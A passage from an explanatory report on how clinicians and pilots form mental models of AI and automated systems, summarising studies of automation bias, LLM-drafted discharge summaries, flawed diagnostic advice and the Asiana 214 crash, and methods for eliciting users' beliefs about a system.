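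The experiments also covered task dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. All of these properties affected participants' mental models and how well participants and the system performed together.

The number of features matters because each added feature increases the number of rules that could describe when a classifier fails. Suppose that each feature is a yes-or-no fact about the patient, and a doctor suspects that the classifier fails when two of these features have particular values. With three features there are 12 possible rules, four for each of the three pairs. With ten features there are 180, and with 20 there are 760. The doctor can rule out only some of them with each patient she sees.

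Inconsistent errors make her task harder still. If one patient in 20 is young with low blood pressure, she will see about three of them in every 60 patients. A classifier that always fails for this group will have given her three wrong answers by then, enough to make her suspicious. If it fails half the time, there is a one in eight chance that all three answers were right, and she may well decide that she can trust it for these patients. Learning the pattern would only partly help, because she would still be wrong half the time if she accepted the advice, and rejecting it all would mean losing the correct answers too.

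People who learn where a system fails can use it better. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of work on explainable AI, describes a user study based on a combat game, in which participants worked with AI systems that had deliberate faults. One system stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood a system's fault were better at deciding when to use it. A player could also lure the enemies out of the bottom left corner and keep the AI on. The review suggests that a simple and consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one whose behaviour is complicated and unpredictable.

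Few real systems have faults as simple as the one with the marines. An LLM that drafts discharge summaries takes in free text, so users have no short list of features to check, and it may draft the same record differently on different days. By Bansal and colleagues' criteria, its error boundary should be among the hardest to learn. A doctor could work with it for months and know that it is sometimes wrong without being able to predict when.

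### Feedback that fails to correct a belief

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians generally went on believing a system even though they could see how each of their decisions turned out and so should eventually have discovered its mistakes.

For each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, physicians decided whether to give a drug still under development. They read in the instructions that an AI system had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. They saw each patient's label before deciding and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, each physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery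 rate without it.

| Experiment | AI label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Less sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Less sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

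In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive" and then rated it as more effective for them. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but the physicians still rated its effectiveness well above zero for both groups.

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and could expect about 19 of the 30 to recover. She treated only 17 of the other patients and could expect about 14 recoveries. The label seemed right because she had treated more of the patients who carried it. To find out that it was wrong, she needed to compare treated with untreated patients in each group, but she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. She had far more untreated patients to compare in the other group, and the average rating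 for that group was almost exactly right, although individual ratings varied widely.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. Vinas and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of causality. People credit a treatment when they give it often and patients often get better. In both experiments, physicians in the "less sensitive" group who gave more doses also rated the drug as more effective, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

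In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the physicians how reliable the AI seemed and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer was significantly related to how closely they followed the labels. Surveying hospital staff about their trust in AI might therefore fail to identify those whom a wrong label would mislead.

It isn't certain that the AI made any difference, because no group of physicians treated the same patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public, produced the same pattern even though the researchers had not said the classification came from an AI. When the physicians saw the label may matter more. They saw it before they decided, and Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system's suggestion if they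 saw it before forming their own judgement.

It is unclear how far the result applies to hospitals. The physicians had no patient histories, no colleagues to ask and only two options, whereas a doctor on a ward has other ways to notice that a label is wrong. Nobody told the physicians whether the classifier had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed it had been. Following a label is also reasonable when the alternative is to withhold a promising drug from patients just to test the software. But the physicians got much better feedback than most doctors do, immediately and for every patient. A junior doctor who signs a faulty discharge summary may never hear what happened next. The experiments show that good feedback on every case can fail to correct a false belief, but not how often this happens in practice. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the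 results until there are more realistic studies.

### Misjudging what the system adds

The physicians in those experiments overestimated the AI, but experts can also underestimate it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the system lacked. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, a trial registration that appears to belong to the same project, describes a design in which each radiologist reads every image under all the conditions, over several rounds. The researchers can then compare each radiologist's own readings across conditions, so that differences in skill between radiologists don't distort the result.

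Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the predictions did not help because the radiologists gave them too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

An invented example illustrates the effect of these mistakes. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain kind of chest X-ray have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The AI flags an image, and such flags are nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds become 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. The radiologist looks at the same image and sees nothing suspicious, an impression that is normally only a third as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it.

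Suppose also that the AI has already accounted for everything she can see in the image. Her impression then adds no information, and the right answer is still 50%. If she counts it as independent evidence, she divides the odds by three and arrives at 25%. If she also underweights the flag, treating it as three times as common rather than nine, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she is back at 10%, so the AI's correct warning has not raised her estimate.

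The same mistakes can cancel out when she and the AI agree. If she sees signs of pneumonia, and that impression is three times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't, treating her impression and the AI's flag as independent raises her estimate to 75%, which is too high. If she also underweights the flag, her estimate happens to fall back to the correct 50%. An observer who looked only at such cases would not notice either mistake.

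This account also explains why a radiologist is right to count contextual information separately from the AI's prediction. A patient's recent operation, for example, isn't visible in the image, so the AI can't have used it. A radiologist may know exactly how accurate a system is and still misuse its predictions because she misjudges how much of her own evidence they already include.

The central result has held through several revisions of the paper. In June 2023, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that AI predictions did not help uniformly. In the August 2026 version, they report that predictions do not improve performance on average, and they still attribute this to the same two mistakes. They conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. An average effect of zero could include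 gains for some radiologists and losses for others, so the conclusion may not hold for every department.

Radiologists undervalued an AI system, while the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments overvalued one. One plausible reason is that the radiologists had strong evidence of their own, an image they knew how to read, while the physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label. If so, users are more likely to over-rely on a system at handovers where they have little other evidence, such as when they receive a summary of a patient they have never met, and to under-rely on it where they are experts with the evidence in front of them.

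### Telling the causes apart

A doctor may sign a faulty AI summary because it was well written, because a salesman impressed her, or because nobody told her about the system's earlier mistakes. An observer can often tell these causes apart by asking what she expected and why, and by comparing her decisions over many cases. The signs below are inferred from the experiments and have not been validated as a checklist, and more than one may apply to the same person.

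| Cause | Sign that an observer would look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from one task to another | The user defends her trust in one task by pointing to success at a different one | "It summarised a very complicated admission, so it can certainly copy a drug list" |
| Descriptions and marketing | People who use the same system expect different things from it, depending on what they heard before they started | The ward that received the sales presentation edits its drafts less than the ward that didn't |
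| An error boundary that is hard to learn | Experienced users know that the system makes mistakes, but they can't say when, or each offers a different rule | After six months, doctors are no better than newcomers at picking out the faulty summaries |
| Feedback that fails to correct the belief | The outcomes contradict the user's belief and she keeps it, often because she rarely makes the choice that would test it | A doctor treats nearly every patient with a "highly sensitive" label and cites the recoveries as proof that the label works |
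| Misjudging what the system adds | The user's estimate hardly moves when the system disagrees with her, even on cases where its record is better than hers | A radiologist who sees nothing on an image dismisses a flag from a system that usually finds what she misses |

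## How a misjudgement becomes an error

A false belief about an AI system causes an error when it leads someone to skip a check, or check the wrong thing, in a case the system gets wrong. The nurse in the opening example left the insulin rate alone because she believed the pump was accounting for the steroid. If the ward had required her to review every infusion after an alarm, she might have found the problem even without learning that her belief was wrong.

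People also skip checks for reasons other than false beliefs. A nurse who understood the pump perfectly might have skipped the check because three other alarms needed answering. Most studies of handovers record uncaught errors, but far fewer record what people believed at the time, so the evidence for a misunderstanding is often indirect.

### Signing a draft

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 trial in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from a standard template or drafted by an LLM, and analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with LLM drafts. Yesil describes the model only as open-weight, meaning its developer has published it for others to run, and says it ran on the hospital's premises.

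The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they did not simply approve what the model wrote. By Yesil's figures, they removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly. Even with so few errors of each type, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few doctors or drafts account for most of the errors.

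An invented example shows how a wrong expansion can escape notice. A doctor examines a child's abdomen and writes "NAD", for "no abnormality detected". The draft expands this to "no apparent distress". This reads well and is probably true of the child, but the result of the examination is lost. An unsupported addition is easier to spot, because a doctor who reads about a rash she doesn't remember has a reason to check the draft.

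Doctors might produce this pattern because they believe that LLMs invent things but copy accurately. Doctors without that belief who read every line with equal care would also produce it if additions are easier to see. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to ask the doctors beforehand which kinds of mistake they expected.

The reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be serious, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. The trial didn't follow the children's long-term health. Its main lesson for hospitals is that an audit should not rely on how often doctors edit drafts. A manager who saw that doctors had edited 83% of drafts might conclude that supervision was working, and would miss the 16 wrong expansions they had left in. Yesil points out that finding those requires comparing the original drafts with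 the signed versions.

Doctors who check AI-drafted discharge summaries mainly for invented statements may be looking for the rarest kind of mistake. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a 10-week pilot at Stanford in which a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries every night for 11 hospital physicians. The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented statements) in 2%. They rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm.

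The Stanford researchers concluded that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but they counted only omissions that physicians had identified. Any that physicians missed would not appear in the figures. To notice an omission, a physician has to remember the missing fact or go back to the record, and nothing in the draft prompts her to do either.

Few other studies could fill this gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 11 concerned administrative work and documentation, and only four of those measured output quality against a correct answer. In most of the 11, researchers asked staff whether the system was useful and fitted into their work.

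### Following advice

Researchers have studied AI advice for decisions much more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

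Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 for ranking the correct diagnosis first. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group had chosen to consult ChatGPT.

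These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group given flawed advice still received unaltered advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points, rather than the average of 14.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians. It could not measure how much the training helped, because no untrained group took part.

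The study also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Other research suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below baseline.

It is less clear that the physicians in Pakistan held a false belief about ChatGPT. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is a plan to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, which is a behaviour rather than a belief. The physicians' course had covered critical evaluation, so they presumably knew that an LLM can be wrong. And because the researchers chose where to put the errors, even an expert on ChatGPT-4o's real weaknesses could not have predicted which three cases contained them. The physicians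 could find the errors only by checking each recommendation against the case.

People can also lose the benefit of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases, half of them with access to an LLM. Their median scores were 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have distrusted good answers, or they may have prompted the model in ways that produced worse ones.

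### Asking the system a question

A user can make a mistake when giving a system a question, before there is any output to check. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios, asking them to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used any source they liked.

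| | LLMs working alone | People using the same LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with LLMs did no better than the control group on either measure. Bean and colleagues have since written that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The models tested were also less capable than current ones.

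The researchers attribute the gap to the interaction between people and models. A person may leave out an important symptom, the model may misinterpret what she types, or she may not recognise the right answer among several suggestions. A false belief can do most damage in the first case. Suppose a man has a severe headache that reached its worst within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. He types that he has had a bad headache since the morning and asks what to take. A doctor would ask how it started. If the man assumes that the model will also ask about any details that matter, he has no reason to mention the sudden onset. The model may then give sensible advice for an ordinary headache.

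The user could not spot his mistake by reading the answer, because it would be a good answer to the question he asked. He can check effectively only beforehand, when he decides what to include, and he has to know that the model may not prompt him for missing details. A score such as 94.9% doesn't measure whether users include the right details, because the researchers gave the models the complete scenario. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do.

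### Taking back control

The clearest evidence of a specific false belief comes from the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. The automation involved was an autothrottle, a conventional control system that adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed.

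The captain flying the approach was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and he selected an autopilot mode to bring it down. Because of the altitude set in the system, the autopilot started a climb instead. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it stopped controlling speed.

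By then, the system had returned control of the speed to the captain, but he believed that the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The pilots' displays showed "HOLD" and the falling airspeed, which eventually dropped to about 103 knots, well below the target of 137. When the crew tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft was less than 100 feet above the ground and could not recover.

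The NTSB concluded that the captain misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It traced this to the complexity of the systems and to shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Neither he nor the instructor adequately monitored airspeed, which also contributed to the crash. Pilots are supposed to monitor it on every approach, whatever they think the autothrottle is doing.

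His belief is one possible explanation for the missed check, since a pilot who thinks the speed is under control has less reason to watch it. The NTSB also listed fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor and the captain's inadequate training in visual approaches among the contributing factors. Investigators can show that each factor was present, but they can't test whether the flight would have ended differently without it. Some of the evidence about the captain's belief also comes from what he told investigators after the crash, so hindsight may have affected his account.

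### Treating silence as good news

The captain at least had a display that showed the change of mode, but a monitoring system that misses a problem may display nothing at all. In a nursing editorial, *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) imagines a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because the system hasn't flagged anything. In a second scene, a nurse receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex.

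These two illustrations show how the same software can lead one person to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, and another to ignore the warnings it does give. The first nurse's belief is mistaken. The second may be right that most alerts are false alarms, but she could still dismiss one that matters.

The most detailed experiment on missing warnings concerns prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe a list of drugs for each of nine fictional patients. Every list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for the patient. The students worked without alerts for three patients, with correct alerts for three, and with faulty alerts for three. The faulty system, a simulation rather than a commercial product, gave no warning about the unsafe drug and a false warning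 about a safe one.

| Alerts | Scenarios in which the student missed the unsafe drug | Scenarios in which the student left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students had an authoritative drug reference within the software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. This general warning was not enough. It did not describe the error boundary, because it left out which types of error the system checked for.

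The rise from 49.1% to 77.8% may not be due to the system's silence alone. For each patient in the faulty condition, the system also raised a false alarm about another drug. A student who dealt with that alarm may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. In the condition without alerts, the researchers told the students that nothing was checking their prescriptions and advised them to use the reference. That advice may have prompted more checking. An experiment with a silent system and no false alarm would give a better estimate of the effect of silence.

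When the alerts were faulty, nearly all the students must have opened drug information at some point. In some scenarios, the researchers interrupted students with a second task while they were looking at this information, and 116 of the 120 were interrupted this way. But 79.3% of those interrupted still missed the unsafe drug. They may have looked up the drug that set off the false alarm, or opened the right page without taking in the warning. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier human factors research that calls the second possibility "looking but not seeing".

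### Other reasons why checks fail

A simple rule shows why it is so hard to identify the cause of a missed check. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of checking. Someone who weighed these up would check when

p × q × L > c.

A false belief that the system is reliable makes p too low. Lack of knowledge lowers q. Incentives change L because a user may count only the consequences that affect her. Time pressure and fatigue raise c.

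Nobody on a ward does this calculation, but some invented numbers show how underestimating the error rate can lead a doctor to skip a worthwhile check. One draft in 50 contains a serious drug error, and a doctor who spends five minutes checking would find it 80% of the time. She thinks preventing such an error would be worth ten hours (600 minutes) of work. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 minutes, so she should do it. If she believes only one draft in 200 contains such an error, the check seems worth only 2.4 minutes, and she signs without checking.

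Her colleague knows the true error rate but has never met the patient, and would find only 20% of the errors. A check by him is also worth 2.4 minutes, so he signs too. A third doctor knows both the error rate and the patient, but she is on a crowded shift where five minutes at the desk does as much damage as 15 on a quiet day, so she signs as well. A hospital that saw only the signatures could not tell that just one of the three had misjudged the software.

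AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, associates automation bias particularly with time pressure and high workload. Lyell and colleagues found no significant effect when they interrupted the students or raised the number of facts in a scenario from six to 17, but an interruption is not the same as a deadline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. This may be compatible with Lyell and colleagues' result, because the drug reference was equally easy to open in every scenario and a longer case history doesn't necessarily make a drug warning harder to look up.

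Both groups in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes, so time pressure alone can't explain why the group with flawed advice did worse. It may have made the wrong recommendations harder to resist, but testing this would require groups with different time limits. The evidence on fatigue is even weaker. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably degraded the Asiana crew's performance, but none of the clinical experiments compared tired participants with rested ones.

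**Incentives.** AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. The tools can be appealing even when they save little time. In the Stanford pilot, more than 65% of the physicians thought the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third estimated savings of over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the main benefit was a lighter mental load, and a physician who checked every sentence against the record would lose much of that benefit.

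Limongi describes a second incentive. Some systems require staff to write a justification whenever they disagree, so agreeing takes less effort. The consequences of a missed error often fall on someone else, such as the patient or the general practitioner who receives a faulty discharge summary. Experiments rarely reproduce these conditions. Lyell and colleagues gave each student two cinema vouchers and a certificate for taking part and asked them to treat the patients as real, but the results did not affect any patient.

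**Lack of knowledge.** A user can't catch an error if she doesn't know the right answer and can't find it. In the prescribing experiment, this could help explain why the students missed 49.1% of the unsafe drugs when they had no alerts. It can't easily explain the rise to 77.8% in the other condition, because the same students took part in both and had the same reference book.

Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*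 also found that more training was strongly protective, but its sample was only 20 radiology residents, who read written descriptions rather than images.

Very experienced radiologists know how to read a mammogram, so lack of knowledge can't explain their fall of 37 points. The experiment may instead have given them a false belief about how often the system was right. Its first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish its credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. By a standard probability formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees ten correct suggestions in a row can reasonably put the chance that the next is correct at 11 in 12, or 92%. Only 70% of the remaining suggestions were correct. To confirm that this belief caused the errors, the researchers would have needed another group that saw some wrong suggestions among the first ten.

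Sometimes people recognise poor advice and still can't do better. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, saw an LLM's response and tried again. When the response was biased, their second answers more often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. But the physicians tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor. Some had apparently noticed a problem without knowing the right diagnosis, which suggests that better knowledge of the model would not have been enough. The estimates are very imprecise. The odds ratio for the main effect is about 46, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800.

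**Complacency.** AHRQ also describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. A user can be complacent even when her mental model of the system is correct, so correcting mental models will not always prevent complacency. For example, she may know that one output in 500 is faulty, and even which kind it is likely to be, and still stop paying attention after 200 good ones.

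### Which studies measured beliefs

The remedy depends on the cause. Better information about the system could help the doctor who underestimates its error rate, but not the one on the crowded shift. The studies' main results do little to distinguish between the two causes.

| Handover | System and date | What got through | Direct evidence of what users believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for signature (trial summarised by Yesil) | Unnamed open-weight LLM, reported in October 2026 | 16 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations | None in the reported results |
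| Advice for a decision (trial in Pakistan) | ChatGPT-4o, June–August 2025 | Correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% with error-free advice | None in the main outcomes |
| Question given to the system (Bean and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, published in 2026 | Users identified relevant conditions in under 34.5% of cases, against 94.9% for the models alone | None in the main results |
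| Control returned (Asiana 214) | Boeing 777 autothrottle, July 2013 | A fall in airspeed that the crew noticed too late | The captain's account after the accident |
| Silence (Lyell and colleagues) | Simulated prescribing alerts, published in 2017 | Students missed the unsafe drug in 77.8% of scenarios, against 49.1% without alerts | None in the outcome measures |

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 healthcare studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports. Trust here means a willingness to depend on a system, based on expectations of how it will perform. A trust score doesn't show which cases a person expects the system to get wrong. The nurse in the opening example and a colleague who knew that the pump had no access to the drug chart might both have rated their trust in it six out of seven.

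The haematology study came closer, because physicians rated individual responses from the LLM. But they rated each response after seeing it, so the ratings show whether they spotted a problem, not whether they expected one.

### Separating the causes

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to change physicians' expectations of an LLM and improved their results. In the trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation. The numerical rating was the average of ratings from three other LLMs. The physicians who saw this extra information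 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is some evidence that lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. A traffic light doesn't supply the diagnosis, so at least some physicians could evidently do better once they had a reason to look again. But the trial doesn't show that they improved because they corrected their beliefs about ChatGPT. The benchmark figure could change what physicians thought of the system in general, while the traffic light marked which answer to doubt, whatever they thought of the system. Because the same physicians saw both, the trial can't show how much each contributed. To separate the effects, Qazi and colleagues would have needed four groups: one with both cues, one with only the benchmark figure, one with only the traffic light, and one with neither.

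A broader experiment could use the same principle to separate the rival explanations. It would need a system with real errors that follow a pattern, since participants can't have true or false beliefs about a pattern that doesn't exist. The system might, for instance, draft drug lists and regularly miss any change made on the day of discharge. The researchers would then vary four things independently:

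- what participants know about the system, by teaching half of them the pattern and giving the others equally long instructions on something irrelevant
- the time available, by setting a short or a generous limit
- the knowledge available for checking, by giving half of them a button that reveals the correct drug list, much as Bansal and colleagues did
- the incentive, by paying half of them for each correct list and the rest a flat fee.

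This makes 16 combinations, but the experiment would not need 16 times as many people. Half of all participants would know the pattern and half would not, so the researchers could use everyone's results to estimate the effect of knowing it, and do the same for the other three conditions. They could also test whether the effect of one condition depended on another, for example whether knowing the pattern helped only those who had time to act on it. To study fatigue, they could randomly schedule sessions for the beginning or end of a shift.

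As well as counting errors, the researchers would need to ask participants how likely the system was to be wrong in particular cases, and record which documents they opened before signing. If teaching the pattern changed the participants' expectations, led them to check more of the faulty lists and reduced the errors, a false belief would be the most likely cause of the errors in the untaught group. If their expectations changed but their checking did not, the researchers would consider time or incentives as the cause. If they checked the faulty lists and still missed the errors, the more likely cause would be lack of knowledge or the "looking but not seeing" that Lyell and colleagues describe.

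Asking participants about their expectations could itself prompt them to check. To test this, the researchers could ask only half of the participants and compare the error rates. They would also need a group that worked without the system, to distinguish errors the system caused from those people would have made anyway.

Complacency would remain difficult to study in this way, because it develops when errors are rare. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to the flawed group were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram experiment. If a system made one error in 200 cases and each participant handled 50, only about one participant in four would see an error. Collecting 200 errors would take about 800 participants. A hospital already using such a system could collect them more easily by regularly comparing a sample of signed drafts with the original records.

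## Asking users what they think the system can do

Asking staff what they think an AI system can do is the most direct way to find out whether they hold a false belief about it. But people seldom have a description of a system ready, and a careless question can lead them to make one up.

Suppose a ward uses a deterioration alert, software that warns nurses when a patient seems likely to become seriously ill. Each time a nurse enters a set of observations, the software calculates a risk score from pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen level and temperature. If a value is missing, it reuses the last one for up to 12 hours. It doesn't read the notes or the drug chart, and its developers tested it only on adults who weren't pregnant. When no alert appears, either the score is low or nobody has entered any observations lately.

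An interviewer needs written facts about how the software works before she starts. Without them, she can record what nurses believe, but she can't tell which beliefs are false. The supplier can provide some of these facts, but the hospital may have to try the software on fictional patients to find others, such as what happens to a missing value.

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, sorts methods for eliciting mental models into four families. In the first, the researcher leads by asking questions. In the second, the participant leads by thinking aloud or teaching the system to someone else. In the third, participants make structured judgements, such as rating their own comprehension or predicting what the system will do. In the fourth, they produce something, such as a drawing or a sorted set of cards. These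 methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

### Interviews

The interviewer talks to one user at a time. She first asks about a real event, such as the last alert the nurse received, and then about specific situations. Afterwards, two people independently compare the answers with the list of facts. An interview can uncover beliefs that nobody would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, and why users hold them.

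The method assumes that people can put their beliefs into words and that they act on what they say. A nurse who has never wondered about missing values will probably guess when asked about them, to be helpful, and her guess then looks like a settled belief. She may also repeat what she was taught in training, especially if the interviewer is her manager. Asking "How do you know?" helps separate answers based on experience from guesses and recitation.

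Brachman and colleagues (2025), in *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, studied 24 people at a large technology company who searched for information using an agentic chatbot, which could choose and carry out some steps itself. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that 17 participants described the chatbot in terms of search, and only nine mentioned concepts such as LLMs. According to O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, users commonly expected the chatbot to follow fixed rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup, and to answer from retrieved information rather than from its training data.

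Users' beliefs about what a system can do affect which errors they look for. Someone who thinks she is using a search engine may worry about a bad source but not about an answer that has no source. Many participants judged answers by simple signs such as length, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers.

Sixteen of the 24 participants wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details the chatbot already provided. A researcher relying only on interviews would have overestimated how many would use an explanation. The participants also worked for a technology company, so nurses might know even less about how a chatbot works.

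### Thinking aloud and teaching back

In a think-aloud session, the user says what she is thinking as she works through a task, while the researcher does little more than remind her to keep talking. On the ward, the session would use a test copy of the software and fictional patients. The method shows users' expectations as they act on them. For example, a nurse who looks at the screen and says "nothing there, he's fine for now" has revealed that she assumes a patient is fine when the system shows nothing, which she might never mention in an interview.

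*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) combined think-aloud sessions with interviews to study people using commercial AI agents. Participants generally completed their tasks, which the researchers had designed to be simple, but their mental models did not match what the agents could do. Counting completed tasks would not have revealed this mismatch.

Thinking aloud can make people slower and more careful than they would be on a normal shift. It also misses habits, because a nurse who dismisses alerts by reflex has no thought to report. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that think-aloud sessions and surveys capture players' conscious responses, and so proposes using records of how people behave in games as further evidence of their mental models.

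In teach-back, the user explains the system to someone else. The researcher might say, "An agency nurse starts here tomorrow. What would you tell her about the alert?" This works best with a real listener, who will notice when an explanation stops making sense. The method is good at exposing gaps, because a user may talk at length about when the alert goes off but have nothing to say about when it doesn't.

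If the nurse doesn't mention that the alert reuses old values, though, she may not know it or may think it too obvious to say, so the listener needs to ask about anything important she leaves out. Teaching also encourages tidy rules, so a nurse who thinks the alert is erratic with elderly patients may not mention this because she can't explain it.

### Drawing and sorting cards

For a drawing, the researcher writes the system's name in the middle of a page. The user adds everything that sends it information and everyone who receives something from it, explaining each line as she draws it. Sanchez and colleagues cite a study that used drawings to explore what people thought surrounded conversational assistants such as Alexa. On the ward, a nurse who drew an arrow from the drug chart to the alert would have made the same mistake as the nurse with the insulin pump.

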